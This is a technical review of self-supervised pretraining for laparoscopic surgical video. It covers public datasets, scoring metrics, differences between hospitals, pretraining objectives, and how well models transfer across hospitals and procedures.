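# Transfer of self-supervised pretraining on surgical video across hospitals and procedures

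## Surgical video, pretraining and where hospitals differ

Self-supervised pretraining trains a neural network on unlabelled data, using a task whose answers come from the data itself, such as matching two altered copies of the same picture. Hospitals record many videos of operations, but labelling them takes hours of an expert's time, so labelled collections stay small. A network pretrained on a large amount of unlabelled video may need fewer labelled examples to learn a task such as identifying which stage an operation has reached.

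The raw video tends to come from a few hospitals and a few kinds of operation, and the finished model may have to work somewhere else. Pretraining might raise a model's scores everywhere. It might also reduce how far those scores drop at a hospital that supplied none of the model's labelled examples. These are different effects, and a study can find one without testing for the other.

### What the camera records and what models do with it

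In laparoscopic (keyhole) surgery, the surgeon works through small cuts with long, thin instruments and watches a screen. The picture comes from a laparoscope, a rigid tube with a camera and a light, which an assistant usually holds. In robot-assisted surgery, the surgeon controls the camera and instruments from a console, but the recordings look broadly similar. Both show a close view of wet tissue, lit from the camera's direction, with a few moving instrument tips. This video is hard for software to analyze. *EndoNet* (Twinanda, Shehata and colleagues, 2016) describes a constantly moving camera, motion blur, smoke, and blood that smears or covers the lens. Every so often, the laparoscope is taken out for cleaning and films the room.

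Much of the research concerns laparoscopic cholecystectomy, a common operation to remove the gallbladder. Phase recognition means identifying which stage of the operation is under way at each moment of the video. Twinanda and colleagues divide the operation into seven phases, from preparation to pulling the gallbladder out, which last on average between 83 seconds and almost 16 minutes. A single frame is often ambiguous because the same grasper and liver appear in several phases. Most systems therefore combine a network that processes individual frames with a second network that models their order in time. Hospitals could use the output to schedule operating rooms or index their video archives.

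Assessing the critical view of safety (CVS) is harder, and more depends on it. Surgeons sometimes mistake the common bile duct, which carries bile to the gut, for the cystic duct, which leads to the gallbladder, and cut it. Mascagni, Alapatt and colleagues (2024), in *Endoscapes2023, A Critical View of Safety and Surgical Scene Segmentation Dataset*, put the cost of a major injury of this kind at a threefold rise in mortality within a year. The safeguard dates from 1995 and has three conditions, which the surgeon should establish before cutting:

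- two tubes and only two, the cystic duct and the cystic artery, connect to the gallbladder
- the hepatocystic triangle, the area around those tubes, is clear of fat and connective tissue
- the lower part of the gallbladder is separate from the liver

A model for this task looks at a frame and gives a yes or no for each condition.

A segmentation model assigns each pixel to a class such as liver, gallbladder or grasper, outlining the organs and instruments. A surgeon might look at these outlines directly, or another model might take them as input when it assesses the critical view.

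### The public datasets

Six public collections are used often. Cholec80, built by Twinanda and colleagues, and Endoscapes, built by Mascagni and colleagues, both contain videos of gallbladder removals in Strasbourg. CholecSeg8k adds pixel labels to part of Cholec80, and *Exploring Optical Flow Inclusion into nnU-Net Framework for Surgical Instrument Segmentation* (2024) describes its contents. *AutoLaparo* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a set of hysterectomies (removals of the womb) from Hong Kong. In *Comparative Validation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Surgical Workflow and Skill Analysis*, Wagner, Müller-Stich and colleagues (2021) collected HeiChole from three German hospitals to test whether good single-hospital results would hold up elsewhere. *Challenges in multi-centric generalization* (Lavanchy, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) compares Strasbourg and Bern on gastric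 bypass, a weight-loss operation.

| Dataset | Hospital | Operation | Size | Main labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cholec80 | University Hospital of Strasbourg | Gallbladder removal | 80 videos, 13 surgeons | 7 phases, 7 tools |
| CholecSeg8k | Strasbourg (from Cholec80) | Gallbladder removal | 8,080 frames from 17 operations | 13 pixel classes |
| Endoscapes | IHU Strasbourg | Gallbladder removal | 201 videos, 22 surgeons | CVS on 11,090 frames |
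| MultiBypass140 | Strasbourg and Bern | Gastric bypass | 70 videos from each | 12 phases, 46 steps |
| HeiChole | Heidelberg University Hospital, Salem Hospital, Sinsheim | Gallbladder removal | 33 videos, 22 hours | 7 phases, instruments, actions, skill |
| AutoLaparo | Prince of Wales Hospital, Hong Kong | Hysterectomy | 21 videos, about 23 hours | 7 phases, 1,800 segmented frames |

Three of the six collections consist entirely of Strasbourg video, and so does half of a fourth. Strasbourg accounts for 351 of the 475 operations, ignoring any overlap between Cholec80 and Endoscapes. Other datasets add labels to the same recordings. For *Cholec80-CVS* (2023), Ríos, Molina-Rodriguez and colleagues in Colombia graded the critical view in the Cholec80 videos. CholecT50 labels surgical actions in 50 videos, 45 of which are also in Cholec80. *How to "train" a surgeon?* (2026) still tests general-purpose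 AI agents on Cholec80, Cholec80-CVS and CholecT50, all of which contain only gallbladder operations from Strasbourg.

Overlap also causes leakage, where pretraining video includes operations from the test set. *Large-scale Self-supervised Video Foundation Model for Intelligent Surgery* (2025) reports that five videos in the Cholec80 test set also appear in another public collection, M2CAI16-Workflow, and excludes them from the test. Anyone who pools public video without such a check may be testing a network on footage it already saw, without labels, during pretraining.

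Test sets are also small, with 7 operations in AutoLaparo's and 9 in HeiChole's. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025), a review of the field, found a median of 22 test videos. At that size, one unusual operation can move an average by a point or more, about as much as some of the differences between initialisations.

Other collections come from Germany and China. *The Dresden Surgical Anatomy Dataset for Abdominal Organ Segmentation* contains 13,195 images with outlines of abdominal organs. *Video Dataset for Surgical Phase, Keypoint, and Instrument Recognition in Laparoscopic Surgery* (2025) covers gallbladder removal at three German centres and warns that practice may differ in other countries. *Optimizing Latent Graph Representations of Surgical Scenes for Zero-Shot Domain Transfer* (2024) introduced the most useful of these collections for studying transfer,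 a set of 70 gallbladder removals from West China Hospital in Sichuan. Its labels follow the Endoscapes protocol, so it can be used to compare hospitals under the same written labelling rules.

### How researchers score a model

Four measures cover nearly all the results. Researchers usually multiply them by 100 and speak of differences in points.

- F1 = 2PR / (P + R). Precision P is the share of the frames a model assigns to a phase that really belong to it; recall R is the share of that phase's frames the model finds.
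- Mean average precision (mAP) ranks frames by the model's confidence, averages the precision at each true positive down the list, and takes the mean over classes, for example the three CVS conditions.
- Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|), where A is the region a model marks and B the region an expert marks.
- The Jaccard index = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, the shared area divided by everything either of them marked.

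According to *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to choosing evaluation measures, Dice is the same as F1 when computed over pixels. A Dice score D converts to a Jaccard index of D / (2 − D), so the same segmentation of one region scores 0.85 on Dice and 0.74 on Jaccard.

Plain accuracy, the share of right answers, is a poor guide to CVS assessment, because most frames do not meet the conditions. Murali, Alapatt and colleagues (2023) report in *The Endoscapes Dataset for Surgical Scene Segmentation, Object Detection, and Critical View* that the three conditions are met in 24.0, 17.1 and 27.1 per cent of frames in the Endoscapes test set. A program that always answered "no" would be right about 77 per cent of the time, so they use mAP instead. But mAP also depends on how common positive frames are, because a model that ranks frames at random scores roughly the share that are positive. That score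 is about 23 on the Endoscapes test set, which comes from Strasbourg, and about 10 on the Sichuan test set, where the conditions are met in only 3.2, 11.8 and 14.9 per cent of frames. Some of a fall in mAP between the two hospitals would therefore come from positive frames being rarer in Sichuan, regardless of what the model had learned.

Scoring rules also vary. *Holistic Surgical Phase Recognition with Hierarchical Input Dependent State Space Models* (2025) uses a relaxed rule on Cholec80, which accepts a prediction of the neighbouring phase within ten seconds of a phase change, and a strict rule on HeiChole. The difference between the two scores would therefore be a poor measure of how the hospitals differ.

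### From raw video to a working model

A model reaches the operating room in three steps. Alapatt, Murali and colleagues (2023) follow the usual research version of these steps in *Jumpstarting Surgical Computer Vision*. They first pretrain ResNet-50, a standard image network, on unlabelled frames to get an initialisation, the weights with which labelled training starts. They then fine-tune the network by training it further on labelled examples of one task. For Cholec80, they use the labels of 40 videos, or of only five or three. Finally, they run the model on videos it has not seen, which in a hospital would be everyday use.

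For comparison, they repeat the fine-tuning from ImageNet weights, which come from training on a large collection of everyday photographs. This is the usual baseline, and surgical pretraining often starts from the same weights. Jaspers, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up self-supervised learning for improved surgical foundation models*, start from ImageNet weights and continue pretraining on 4.7 million surgical frames. In such cases, the comparison measures the value of adding surgical video to photographs. A frozen encoder is an alternative to fine-tuning that needs less computation, because the pretrained weights stay fixed and only a small added part learns the task.

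The pretraining source is the set of hospitals and procedures that the unlabelled video comes from, and the label source is the set that the labelled video comes from. The test site is the hospital whose video is used to compute the score. All three can be the same hospital or three different ones, and a result is hard to interpret without knowing which.

### What changes from one hospital to the next

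A domain shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Alapatt and colleagues list instruments, workflow, lighting, recording hardware, software and patients among the things that vary between hospitals. Expert labelling also varies.

Pretraining uses no labels, so the differences that matter are in how the video looks and what it contains. The look can vary even between hospitals in the same city, as it does in HeiChole. Heidelberg University Hospital recorded with a Karl Storz camera at 960 × 540 pixels and 25 frames a second. Salem Hospital, also in Heidelberg, used a Richard Wolf camera, mostly at 1920 × 1080 and 50 frames a second, though three of its videos are at 720 × 576 and 25 frames a second. Camera makers also process colour, contrast and sharpness differently before the picture reaches the recorder. The instruments in view come from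 different vendors.

Recording and editing practices also differ. When the camera leaves the body, Wagner and colleagues replace the frames with white ones, Lavanchy and colleagues black them out, and Wang and colleagues cut them. Only some videos have black borders. These differences are unrelated to surgery, but a network can use them to tell videos apart, which pretraining tasks often reward.

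Fine-tuning ties appearances to labels, so differences in surgical technique matter at this stage. In the Strasbourg gastric bypasses, surgeons routinely divide the omentum, a fatty apron over the bowel, and close two gaps in the tissue that holds the bowel in place. Surgeons in Bern do neither routinely. The average Bern video is 38 minutes shorter and contains two fewer phases and six fewer steps. A model that learns the usual order of steps in Strasbourg will therefore be partly wrong about Bern. Order can vary even within one hospital. Wang and colleagues note that some surgeons finish a stage on both sides of the womb before starting the next, while others finish one side first.

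Fine-tuning can also teach a model shortcuts, which are features that correlate with the right answer in the training data but aren't the reason for it. Protserov, Repalo and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, studied models that mark where it is safe to cut. Surgeons mostly hold their tools in the safe zone and point the light at it, and the models' answers changed when the tools moved or the lighting changed. In the worst case, under simulated light, a model marked as safe 5 per cent of the pixels it had previously marked as dangerous. Randomly splitting the same collection into training and test videos puts the shortcut in both, so it can't be detected from the test score.

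Datasets can label similar video differently. In Cholec80, from Strasbourg, a tool counts as present if at least half of its tip is visible. In HeiChole, from Heidelberg, the label starts when the tip appears and continues while only the shaft remains in view. A model that has learned the Cholec80 rule perfectly will therefore be marked wrong on some HeiChole frames. *SurgStreamer* (2026) keeps the tool labels of Cholec80 and CholecT50 separate for a similar reason, although the two datasets share most of their operations. The labellers' training also differs. Three medical students marked the phases in HeiChole and settled disagreements by discussion, while two board-certified surgeons marked those in MultiBypass140. *Artificial intelligence in the operating room* (Paracchini, Taliento and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 studies and found that the description of labelling was one of the main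 weaknesses, with some studies giving little detail on who did it or by what criteria.

Experts often disagree about the critical view. The three surgeons who graded Endoscapes reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.38 on whether a frame met all three conditions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. The grading procedure also affects the result, even for the same patients at the same hospital. One surgeon who assessed each of the 201 videos as a whole found the two-tubes condition met in 170. When three surgeons graded one frame every five seconds and the majority decided, the condition was met at least once in only about 114 videos, based on the rates in Murali and colleagues. Experts agree more when outlining anatomy. In *ATLAS* (2026), a segmentation dataset covering several procedures, two annotators reached a Dice of 0.85. For either task, a model cannot be expected to agree with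 a new hospital's experts better than experts agree with each other.

In practice, these differences occur together, and patients differ too. Wagner and colleagues cite a review in which 8.9 per cent of people had more than one cystic artery, and in 18.5 per cent the artery lay outside its textbook position. Inflammation and scarring also change how the anatomy looks, and some hospitals treat more of these cases than others.

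Pretraining on raw video could plausibly help with some items on this list. A network trained on video from many cameras may learn to ignore colour casts, and one trained on video of many techniques may represent them better. Pretraining seems unlikely to help with labelling rules, because the unlabelled video does not contain them.

### Pretraining gain and external drop

Write S(start, site) for the score of a model with a given initialisation at a given test site. The two quantities are then:

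pretraining gain at a site = S(surgical, site) − S(ImageNet, site)

external drop for a start = S(start, label source) − S(start, outside hospital)

The gain is the difference in performance between two models at the same hospital, with the same labels and the same test. The drop is how much one model's performance falls between the hospital that supplied the labels and a hospital that supplied none. An invented example shows how the two measures can diverge.

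| Initialisation | Score at the label source | Score at an outside hospital | External drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Surgical | 85 | 65 | 20 |

Surgical pretraining raises the score by 5 points at both hospitals, from 80 to 85 at the original hospital and from 60 to 65 at the outside one. The outside hospital's score is 20 points lower with or without surgical pretraining, so the published result overstates performance there by as much as before.

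A line of algebra gives the general rule:

drop(ImageNet) − drop(surgical) = gain(outside hospital) − gain(label source)

So pretraining shrinks the drop only when it helps more outside than at home. If the surgical start had scored 70 outside, the gain there would have been 10 and the drop 15. If it had scored 62, pretraining would still have helped at both hospitals, but the drop would have grown to 23. The drop can also shrink because the model does worse at home. Scores of 75 at home and 60 outside give a drop of 15, even though the model is no better outside. The gain and the drop are therefore of little use without the scores used to calculate them.

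When a model performs worse at a new hospital, part of the drop can come from videos that are harder, not just unfamiliar. Lavanchy and colleagues trained the same kind of model separately on each hospital's own gastric bypass videos and tested it at the same hospital. Its F1 for phases was 79.9 in Strasbourg and 62.4 in Bern, where the phases are less predictable. A model trained in Strasbourg and tested in Bern would therefore be working with videos that are both harder and unfamiliar. Comparing it with a model trained on Bern's own labels helps separate the two effects.

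Most published studies of surgical pretraining measure only the gain over ImageNet pretraining, and only on video from the same source as the labels. On Endoscapes, Murali and colleagues report a mAP of 51.5 for a ResNet-50 with ImageNet pretraining and 57.4 with surgical pretraining, a gain of 5.9 points, with labels and test videos both from Strasbourg. Alapatt and colleagues use one of the more careful designs, varying the pretraining source across seven hospitals, but each of their tasks takes its labels and test videos from a single dataset. Measuring the external drop requires running both finished models at a hospital that supplied no labels and having that hospital's video labelled by the same rules, which is the more expensive step.

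## What self-supervised training learns from surgical video

In self-supervised pretraining, a network learns a task by minimising a loss, which measures how badly it does the task. Later users keep the encoder, the part of the network that turns a frame or short clip into a list of numbers called features. A model that recognises phases or assesses the critical view then takes these features as input. Four types of task are common on surgical video, and each trains the encoder to retain different information about the image.

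### Contrastive learning

Contrastive learning trains an encoder to pick out two altered copies of the same image from among copies of other images. The alterations, called augmentations, include random crops, rotations and changes of brightness, contrast and saturation. MoCo v2, a widely used version, repeats four steps:

1. The program makes two augmented copies of a frame.
2. The encoder turns one copy into features x, and a second network, the momentum encoder, turns the other into x⁺.
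3. The program compares x with x⁺ and with the features x⁻ of K other frames, which it keeps in a queue.
4. It adjusts the encoder to lower the loss and adds x⁺ to the queue.

The loss is InfoNCE, which Ramesh, Srivastav and colleagues (2022), in *Dissecting Self-Supervised Learning Methods for Surgical Computer Vision*, write in this form:

L = −log [ exp(x·x⁺/τ) / ( exp(x·x⁺/τ) + Σₖ exp(x·xₖ⁻/τ) ) ]

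The product x·x⁺ is large when the two frames' features are similar, and the temperature τ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences. The loss falls when copies of one frame get similar features and different frames get different ones. After each step, the momentum encoder's weights become λθₘ + (1 − λ)θ, where θ is the main encoder's weights and λ is just below 1. Because the momentum encoder's weights change slowly, old entries in the queue stay comparable with new ones. SimCLR is a simpler method that has no queue and instead compares each frame with the others in the current batch.

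Representing any property that survives augmentation and differs between frames helps the encoder meet its training objective. The encoder can ignore properties that augmentation scrambles or that all the frames share without doing worse on that objective.

### Self-distillation

DINO does without the comparison to other frames. It uses two networks of the same design, a student and a teacher. The student receives large and small crops of an image, the teacher receives only the large ones, and the student learns to reproduce the teacher's output. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's. With s and t for the two outputs, the loss is:

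L = −Σⱼ Pₜ(j) log Pₛ(j), where Pₛ = softmax(s/τₛ) and Pₜ = softmax((t − c)/τₜ)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1, and c is a running average of the teacher's outputs. (Ramesh and colleagues print the two distributions the other way round, but in DINO the teacher's is the target.)

Subtracting c guards against collapse, in which both networks give the same output for every image and so agree perfectly without learning anything. Hirsch, Caron and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Supervised Learning for Endoscopic Video Analysis*, tested such safeguards in Masked Siamese Networks (MSN), a related method that also hides part of the student's image and compares both networks' outputs with a set of learned prototypes. When they removed the two terms that spread images across the prototypes, the phase recognition score on Cholec80 fell from 69.8 to 34.0.

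DINO rewards features that a small crop shares with the whole frame, which may suit surgery less well than everyday photographs. A dog is recognisable from most parts of its body, but the evidence for a surgical phase can be spread across the frame. Ramesh and colleagues suggest this may be why adding more small crops, which usually helps with photographs, made their surgical models worse.

### Masked reconstruction

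A masked autoencoder (MAE) cuts an image into square patches and hides most of them. The encoder processes the visible patches, and a second network, the decoder, fills in the missing pixels. For the set M of hidden patches, the loss is the average squared error:

L = (1/|M|) Σ ‖x̂ᵢ − xᵢ‖², summed over the patches i in M

VideoMAE applies the same loss to clips. It hides the same patches in every frame, so the network cannot copy them from an earlier frame. Among released surgical models, *SurgWorld* (2026) lists EndoViT as a masked autoencoder trained on single images and GSViT as a model that predicts the next frame.

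This loss rewards an encoder for keeping any information that helps it reconstruct the hidden pixels, including colour, texture, lighting and position. *SurgMotion* (Wu, Holm and colleagues, 2026) argues that this wastes much of a surgical network's capacity on smoke, reflections and moving fluid. The network can't predict these in detail, but the loss still penalises every error.

### Prediction in latent space

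V-JEPA also hides part of a clip, but it predicts the features of the hidden part instead of its pixels. Wu and colleagues build SurgMotion on this method. They divide the picture into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and follow each patch location through the clip as a "tube". The encoder processes only the visible tubes, and a predictor estimates features ẑᵢ for the hidden ones. Meanwhile a target encoder, whose weights are a moving average of the main encoder's, processes the full clip and produces the features zᵢ that the predictor should match. The basic V-JEPA loss is:

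L = (1/|M|) Σ ‖ẑᵢ − sg(zᵢ)‖₁, summed over the tubes i in M

Here ‖·‖₁ sums the absolute differences, and sg (stop-gradient) means training does not adjust the target to make the prediction easier. SurgMotion gives more weight to tubes with more movement, which tend to contain instruments. It also adds a term that keeps the features varied, because smooth, uniform tissue makes collapse more likely.

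The target encoder can leave out smoke and glare, in which case the training loss doesn't penalise the predictor for failing to predict them. The method favours content that can be predicted from the visible part of the clip. Moving instruments are partly predictable, but a fixed background is easier to predict.

### How a hospital could leave its mark

Suppose the pretraining video comes in equal parts from eight hospitals, each with its own colour tone. A contrastive encoder that recognised only the hospital could rule out seven eighths of a queue of K frames as matches for a given frame. Its loss would fall by about log 8, or 2.1, from about log K to about log(K/8). With a queue of 65,536 frames, the loss would fall from 11.1 to 9.0. Recognising the hospital therefore lowers the loss but is far from enough to solve the task.

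With video from only one hospital, encoding which hospital a frame came from reduces the training loss by log 1, which is zero. Adding hospitals makes the training video more varied, which may help the encoder work elsewhere, but it also starts to reward the encoder for representing that information.

Models can also learn the same cue under the other objectives. In DINO, a small crop often misses a black border or corner overlay, but every crop contains the colour tone. A masked autoencoder has to reproduce the tone in the hidden patches, so the features must carry it to the decoder if it varies between videos.

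Augmentation can remove a cue that a model might otherwise rely on, such as colour. Two crops of one frame have nearly the same colours, which Ramesh and colleagues call an "easy shortcut" for matching them. They pretrained models with four methods on Cholec80 and trained a simple classifier on the frozen features. Adding random colour changes to the geometric augmentations raised the average phase F1 from 55.4 to 63.5 and the tool mAP from 52.0 to 56.5. Hirsch and colleagues found a smaller effect with MSN, from 67.4 to 69.8. All of this video is from Strasbourg, so the results concern colour as a way to tell frames apart and don't test whether models use it to identify the hospital.

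Augmentation also removes only the variation it imitates. Random changes in brightness and saturation cover some of the differences between cameras, but they don't imitate a text overlay, a black border, the sharpening a camera applies or the shape of one manufacturer's grasper.

Experiments on much simpler videos support part of the argument. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) trained encoders on clips of a moving dot against a noisy background. When the background changed with every frame, latent prediction learned where the dot was. When each clip had its own fixed background, latent prediction failed, while pixel reconstruction still worked unless the noise was very bright. The paper also proves that an encoder can copy the background, ignore the dot and reach zero loss. *H-JEPA* (2026) objects that the proof doesn't show that training prefers such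 an encoder.

Later experiments suggest the preference is real, at least for contrastive prediction. In *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, Gulati and Nemenman (2026) added noise that stayed fixed within a recording to the dot clips and to real video of a pendulum. They give lighting and dust on the lens as everyday examples of such noise. The features learned from the pendulum video clustered by recording instead of by the pendulum's angle, and as the noise grew stronger, the error in estimating the angle from them approached that of random guessing.

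Gulati and Nemenman then took the loss's non-matching frames from the same recording, where the fixed noise is identical and so cannot help the network tell frames apart. The error dropped to about the level of a network trained with labels. A surgical version could compare each frame only with others from the same operation or the same hospital. This method needs recordings that pass through a wide range of states, and a complete operation may well do so.

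Surgical pretraining differs from these toy experiments. MoCo v2 matches two copies of the same frame, so recognising the recording is not enough to find the match, and V-JEPA uses no non-matching examples. The experiments show that a predictive loss can favour a fixed cue over the content of interest, but they do not measure how strongly the losses used on surgical video do this.

Features that reveal the hospital are also not necessarily harmful, because fine-tuning may teach the model to ignore them. This is harder if a label is more common in one hospital's videos than in others, because the hospital then helps predict the label. If all the labelled videos come from one hospital, these features don't vary during fine-tuning, so the model doesn't learn how to handle the values they take at other hospitals.

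### Measuring whether features reveal the hospital

In pathology, where models examine microscope images of tissue, researchers have directly measured how well a model's features identify the medical centre an image came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tested ten pretrained models on 2,000 image patches covering five types of cancer and five medical centres. It trained a simple classifier to identify the centre from each model's features. Always guessing the same centre would be right at most 25 per cent of the time. With features from one of the models, Phikon-v2, the classifier was right 99.3 per cent of the time, compared with 83.0 per cent for the type of cancer.

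They also defined a robustness index, based on the 50 patches whose features are closest to those of each patch:

R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

Both counts include all patches. Only one of the ten models scored above 1, at 1.2, so in the other nine a patch's neighbours shared its centre more often than its disease. This also affected diagnoses. When a nearest-neighbour classifier using Phikon-v2 predicted the wrong cancer, the closest misleading patch came from the same centre as the test patch more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent expected by chance.

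Later work turned the index into a benchmark with 34 centres. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) attributes the differences between centres to staining, scanners, surgical technique and laboratory protocols. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) examined the effect on predictions for whole slides. Most models got worse as the correlation between centre and diagnosis in the training data was increased. CONCH and KEEP, two models that had learned from text as well as images, carried less information about the centre, and their performance fell less on breast cancer. Text is probably not the whole explanation, because PLIP also learned from text and its features cluster strongly by centre in *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025).

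Comparable measurements for laparoscopic video are hard to find. Jaspers and colleagues saw the features of their SurgeNet models cluster by procedure, which is a different property. *Mitigating Biases in Surgical Operating Rooms with Geometry* (2025) studied networks trained to recognise individual staff members in video of the team around the operating table. The networks relied on shoes and visible street clothes, and in a different operating room their accuracy was only 47 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for models that used three-dimensional shape. These networks learned from labels, so the result is evidence about shortcuts in operating-room video, and little can be inferred from it about self-supervised pretraining.

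The pathology figures may not apply to surgical video. A laboratory's stain tints the whole slide, whereas in surgery the light, the distance to the tissue and the amount of blood change from minute to minute within one operation. The test would be easy to run on surgical features. The HeiChole training set from Wagner and colleagues contains 12 operations from Heidelberg University Hospital and 12 from Salem Hospital, recorded with different makes of camera. A researcher could train a classifier to predict the hospital from frozen features, then test it on operations it was not trained on. Running the same test on ImageNet features would show how much information about the hospital surgical pretraining had added or removed.

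### An early comparison of methods on Cholec80

Much of the later work followed the pattern of a 2022 study by Ramesh and colleagues. They pretrained ResNet-50 on 40 Cholec80 videos with MoCo v2, SimCLR, DINO and SwAV. SwAV trains the network to put two copies of an image in the same cluster. They left out masked methods, which would have needed a different kind of network.

After fine-tuning on all 40 labelled videos, the self-supervised methods had phase F1 scores between 70.3 and 71.8, and ImageNet weights alone gave 71.5. Pretraining on surgical video helped more when labels were scarce. With five labelled videos, MoCo v2 raised phase F1 by 6.1 points over the ImageNet initialisation and tool mAP from 60.0 to 74.7. Phase F1 also depended heavily on which labelled videos were used, with a standard deviation of about 5 points.

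The starting weights mattered more than the choice of self-supervised method. Pretraining on surgical video worked best when it started from weights trained on ImageNet with labels. With MoCo v2, these weights led to an F1 for phase recognition up to 12 points higher than random weights or self-supervised ImageNet weights did. Sampling more than one frame per second brought no consistent benefit, probably because neighbouring frames are so similar.

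Ramesh and colleagues then took the MoCo v2 encoder pretrained on Cholec80 and fine-tuned it on other datasets, including CATARACTS and CaDIS. CATARACTS contains videos of cataract operations from Brest, and CaDIS adds outlines of instruments and eye anatomy to frames from those videos.

| Labels and test | ImageNet, all labels | Cholec80 pretraining, all labels | ImageNet, 2–3 labelled videos | Cholec80 pretraining, 2–3 labelled videos |
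|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeiChole, phases (F1) | 58.6 | 64.7 | 27.6 | 39.0 |
| HeiChole, tools (mAP) | 62.5 | 66.9 | 25.1 | 30.3 |
| CATARACTS, steps (F1) | 75.2 | 74.5 | 52.8 | 50.7 |
| CATARACTS, tools (mAP) | 56.1 | 47.6 | 26.9 | 19.0 |
| CaDIS, 8 classes (F1) | 86.9 | 87.1 | 79.5 | 81.4 |

Pretraining on Cholec80, a set of gallbladder videos from Strasbourg, helped on gallbladder operations in Germany but hurt tool detection in eye surgery videos from Brest. Pretraining with the same method on CATARACTS, the eye surgery video, raised the tool score to 57.3 with all the labels, so the method itself did not cause the loss. For outlining structures in the eye, however, Cholec80 pretraining did as well as pretraining on eye surgery when two labelled videos were used, perhaps because edges and regions look more alike across operations than instruments do. Hospital and procedure both changed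 between Strasbourg and Brest, so the losses can't be attributed to either one alone.

The study describes the HeiChole result as robustness to a different clinical centre. More exactly, pretraining still helped when the pretraining and fine-tuning videos came from different hospitals. The fine-tuning labels and the test videos both came from the German hospitals, so the experiment does not measure how much performance drops when a fine-tuned model is tested at an outside hospital.

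### Five objectives on one collection of video

By 2026, released surgical models differed in both their training video and their objectives, so it was hard to tell which was responsible for a good score. In *A generalizable foundation model for intraoperative understanding across surgical procedures*, Park, Jeon and colleagues (2026) compared five objectives on the same video. They combined 14 public datasets with 100 liver operations from their own hospital in Seoul, about 4.3 million frames in all. They trained the same medium-sized vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, with each objective, starting every run from ImageNet weights.

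Three of the objectives were MAE, MSN and MoCo v3, a transformer-based successor to MoCo v2. The other two, SimDINO and SimDINOv2, simplify DINO and its successor DINOv2 by replacing several safeguards against collapse with one explicit term in the loss. SimDINOv2 came out best on most of 15 tasks with a frozen encoder. Park and colleagues then used it to train a larger network, and their final model, ZEN, learned to reproduce the features of that network and of an existing surgical model. The phase recognition scores (F1) of the five objectives look different once the encoder is fine-tuned:

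| Pretraining | Cholec80, frozen | Cholec80, fine-tuned | MultiBypass140, frozen | MultiBypass140, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 68.3 | 73.2 | 63.9 | 67.6 |
| MoCo v3 | 67.9 | 74.0 | 66.1 | 68.9 |
| MAE | 70.2 | 77.3 | 66.1 | 69.0 |
| MSN | 57.1 | 74.6 | 61.8 | 70.5 |
| SimDINO | 72.6 | 79.4 | 70.8 | 72.0 |
| SimDINOv2 | 74.5 | 79.0 | 70.4 | 68.5 |

After fine-tuning, SimDINO has a higher average than SimDINOv2 on both datasets. On AutoLaparo, the hysterectomy set that Park and colleagues kept out of pretraining, SimDINO scores 74.2 and SimDINOv2 scores 69.8. But the gap on Cholec80 is well within the variation between runs, and the AutoLaparo test has only six videos. The evidence supports self-distillation in general more strongly than it supports either version.

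Park and colleagues also used different criteria to choose checkpoints, the saved states of a network during training. They chose the MAE checkpoint by its reconstruction error and the other four by their scores on two of the tasks in the comparison, segmentation on CholecSeg8k and action recognition on CholecT50. This probably put MAE at a disadvantage. Even so, fine-tuned MAE beat MoCo v3 and MSN on Cholec80, which doesn't fit well with the view that pixel reconstruction is poorly suited to surgical video.

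None of the five objectives predicts features in latent space the way V-JEPA does, so the comparison can't confirm or refute Wu and colleagues' argument for that approach. In *Data-Efficient Surgical Phase Segmentation in Small-Incision Cataract Surgery* (2026), V-JEPA 2 did poorly on cataract video, while DINOv3, a later relative of DINO, did well. The two models were trained on different general-purpose data, so their objectives may not explain the difference in results.

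### Frozen and fine-tuned tests

With a frozen encoder, a model scores well only if its features already contain the useful information in a form that a small added part can use. Fine-tuning can change the features, so it tests whether the pretrained weights are a good starting point. The two tests can rank the same models differently. On Cholec80, MSN's frozen features scored 11 points below ImageNet's, but after fine-tuning MSN was slightly ahead. On AutoLaparo, it went from 10 points behind to more than 5 ahead.

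The size of the added part also affects a frozen score. In their augmentation tests, Ramesh and colleagues used a linear classifier that labels one frame at a time. Park and colleagues trained a network that processes the features across the whole video, which can make up for features that are ambiguous in a single frame, so the two groups' frozen scores are not comparable.

Frozen and fine-tuned evaluations each have limits as tests of transfer to a new hospital. A frozen encoder processes video the same way whichever hospital supplied the labels, so it keeps any breadth it gained in pretraining. It also keeps any hospital-specific cues in its features and cannot recover details that pretraining discarded. Fine-tuning can recover those details and suppress the cues, but it adjusts the whole network to the label source and may reduce its breadth. Fine-tuning can lower performance even without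 a change of hospital. SimDINOv2's average fell by nearly 2 points on both MultiBypass140 and AutoLaparo, though the runs varied by more than that.

A high score with a frozen encoder at the hospital that supplied the labelled videos doesn't guarantee a small drop at an outside hospital, before or after fine-tuning. Separating the possible causes of a drop takes four scores for each initialisation, with the encoder frozen and fine-tuned at each of the two hospitals. If the drop is small when the encoder is frozen and large after fine-tuning, the labelled training is the likelier cause. If the drop is large in both cases, the features may depend on the hospital, or the outside videos may be harder.

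## Controlled experiments on hospital and procedure

Ramesh and colleagues changed both the hospital and the operation when they moved from gallbladder video in Strasbourg to cataract video in Brest, so either could explain the drop in tool detection performance. Alapatt and colleagues changed one at a time and kept the number of pretraining videos about the same. They concluded that pretraining on video of a different operation reduces performance more than pretraining on video from a different hospital. Their results mostly support this for phase recognition, but are less clear for the critical view of safety.

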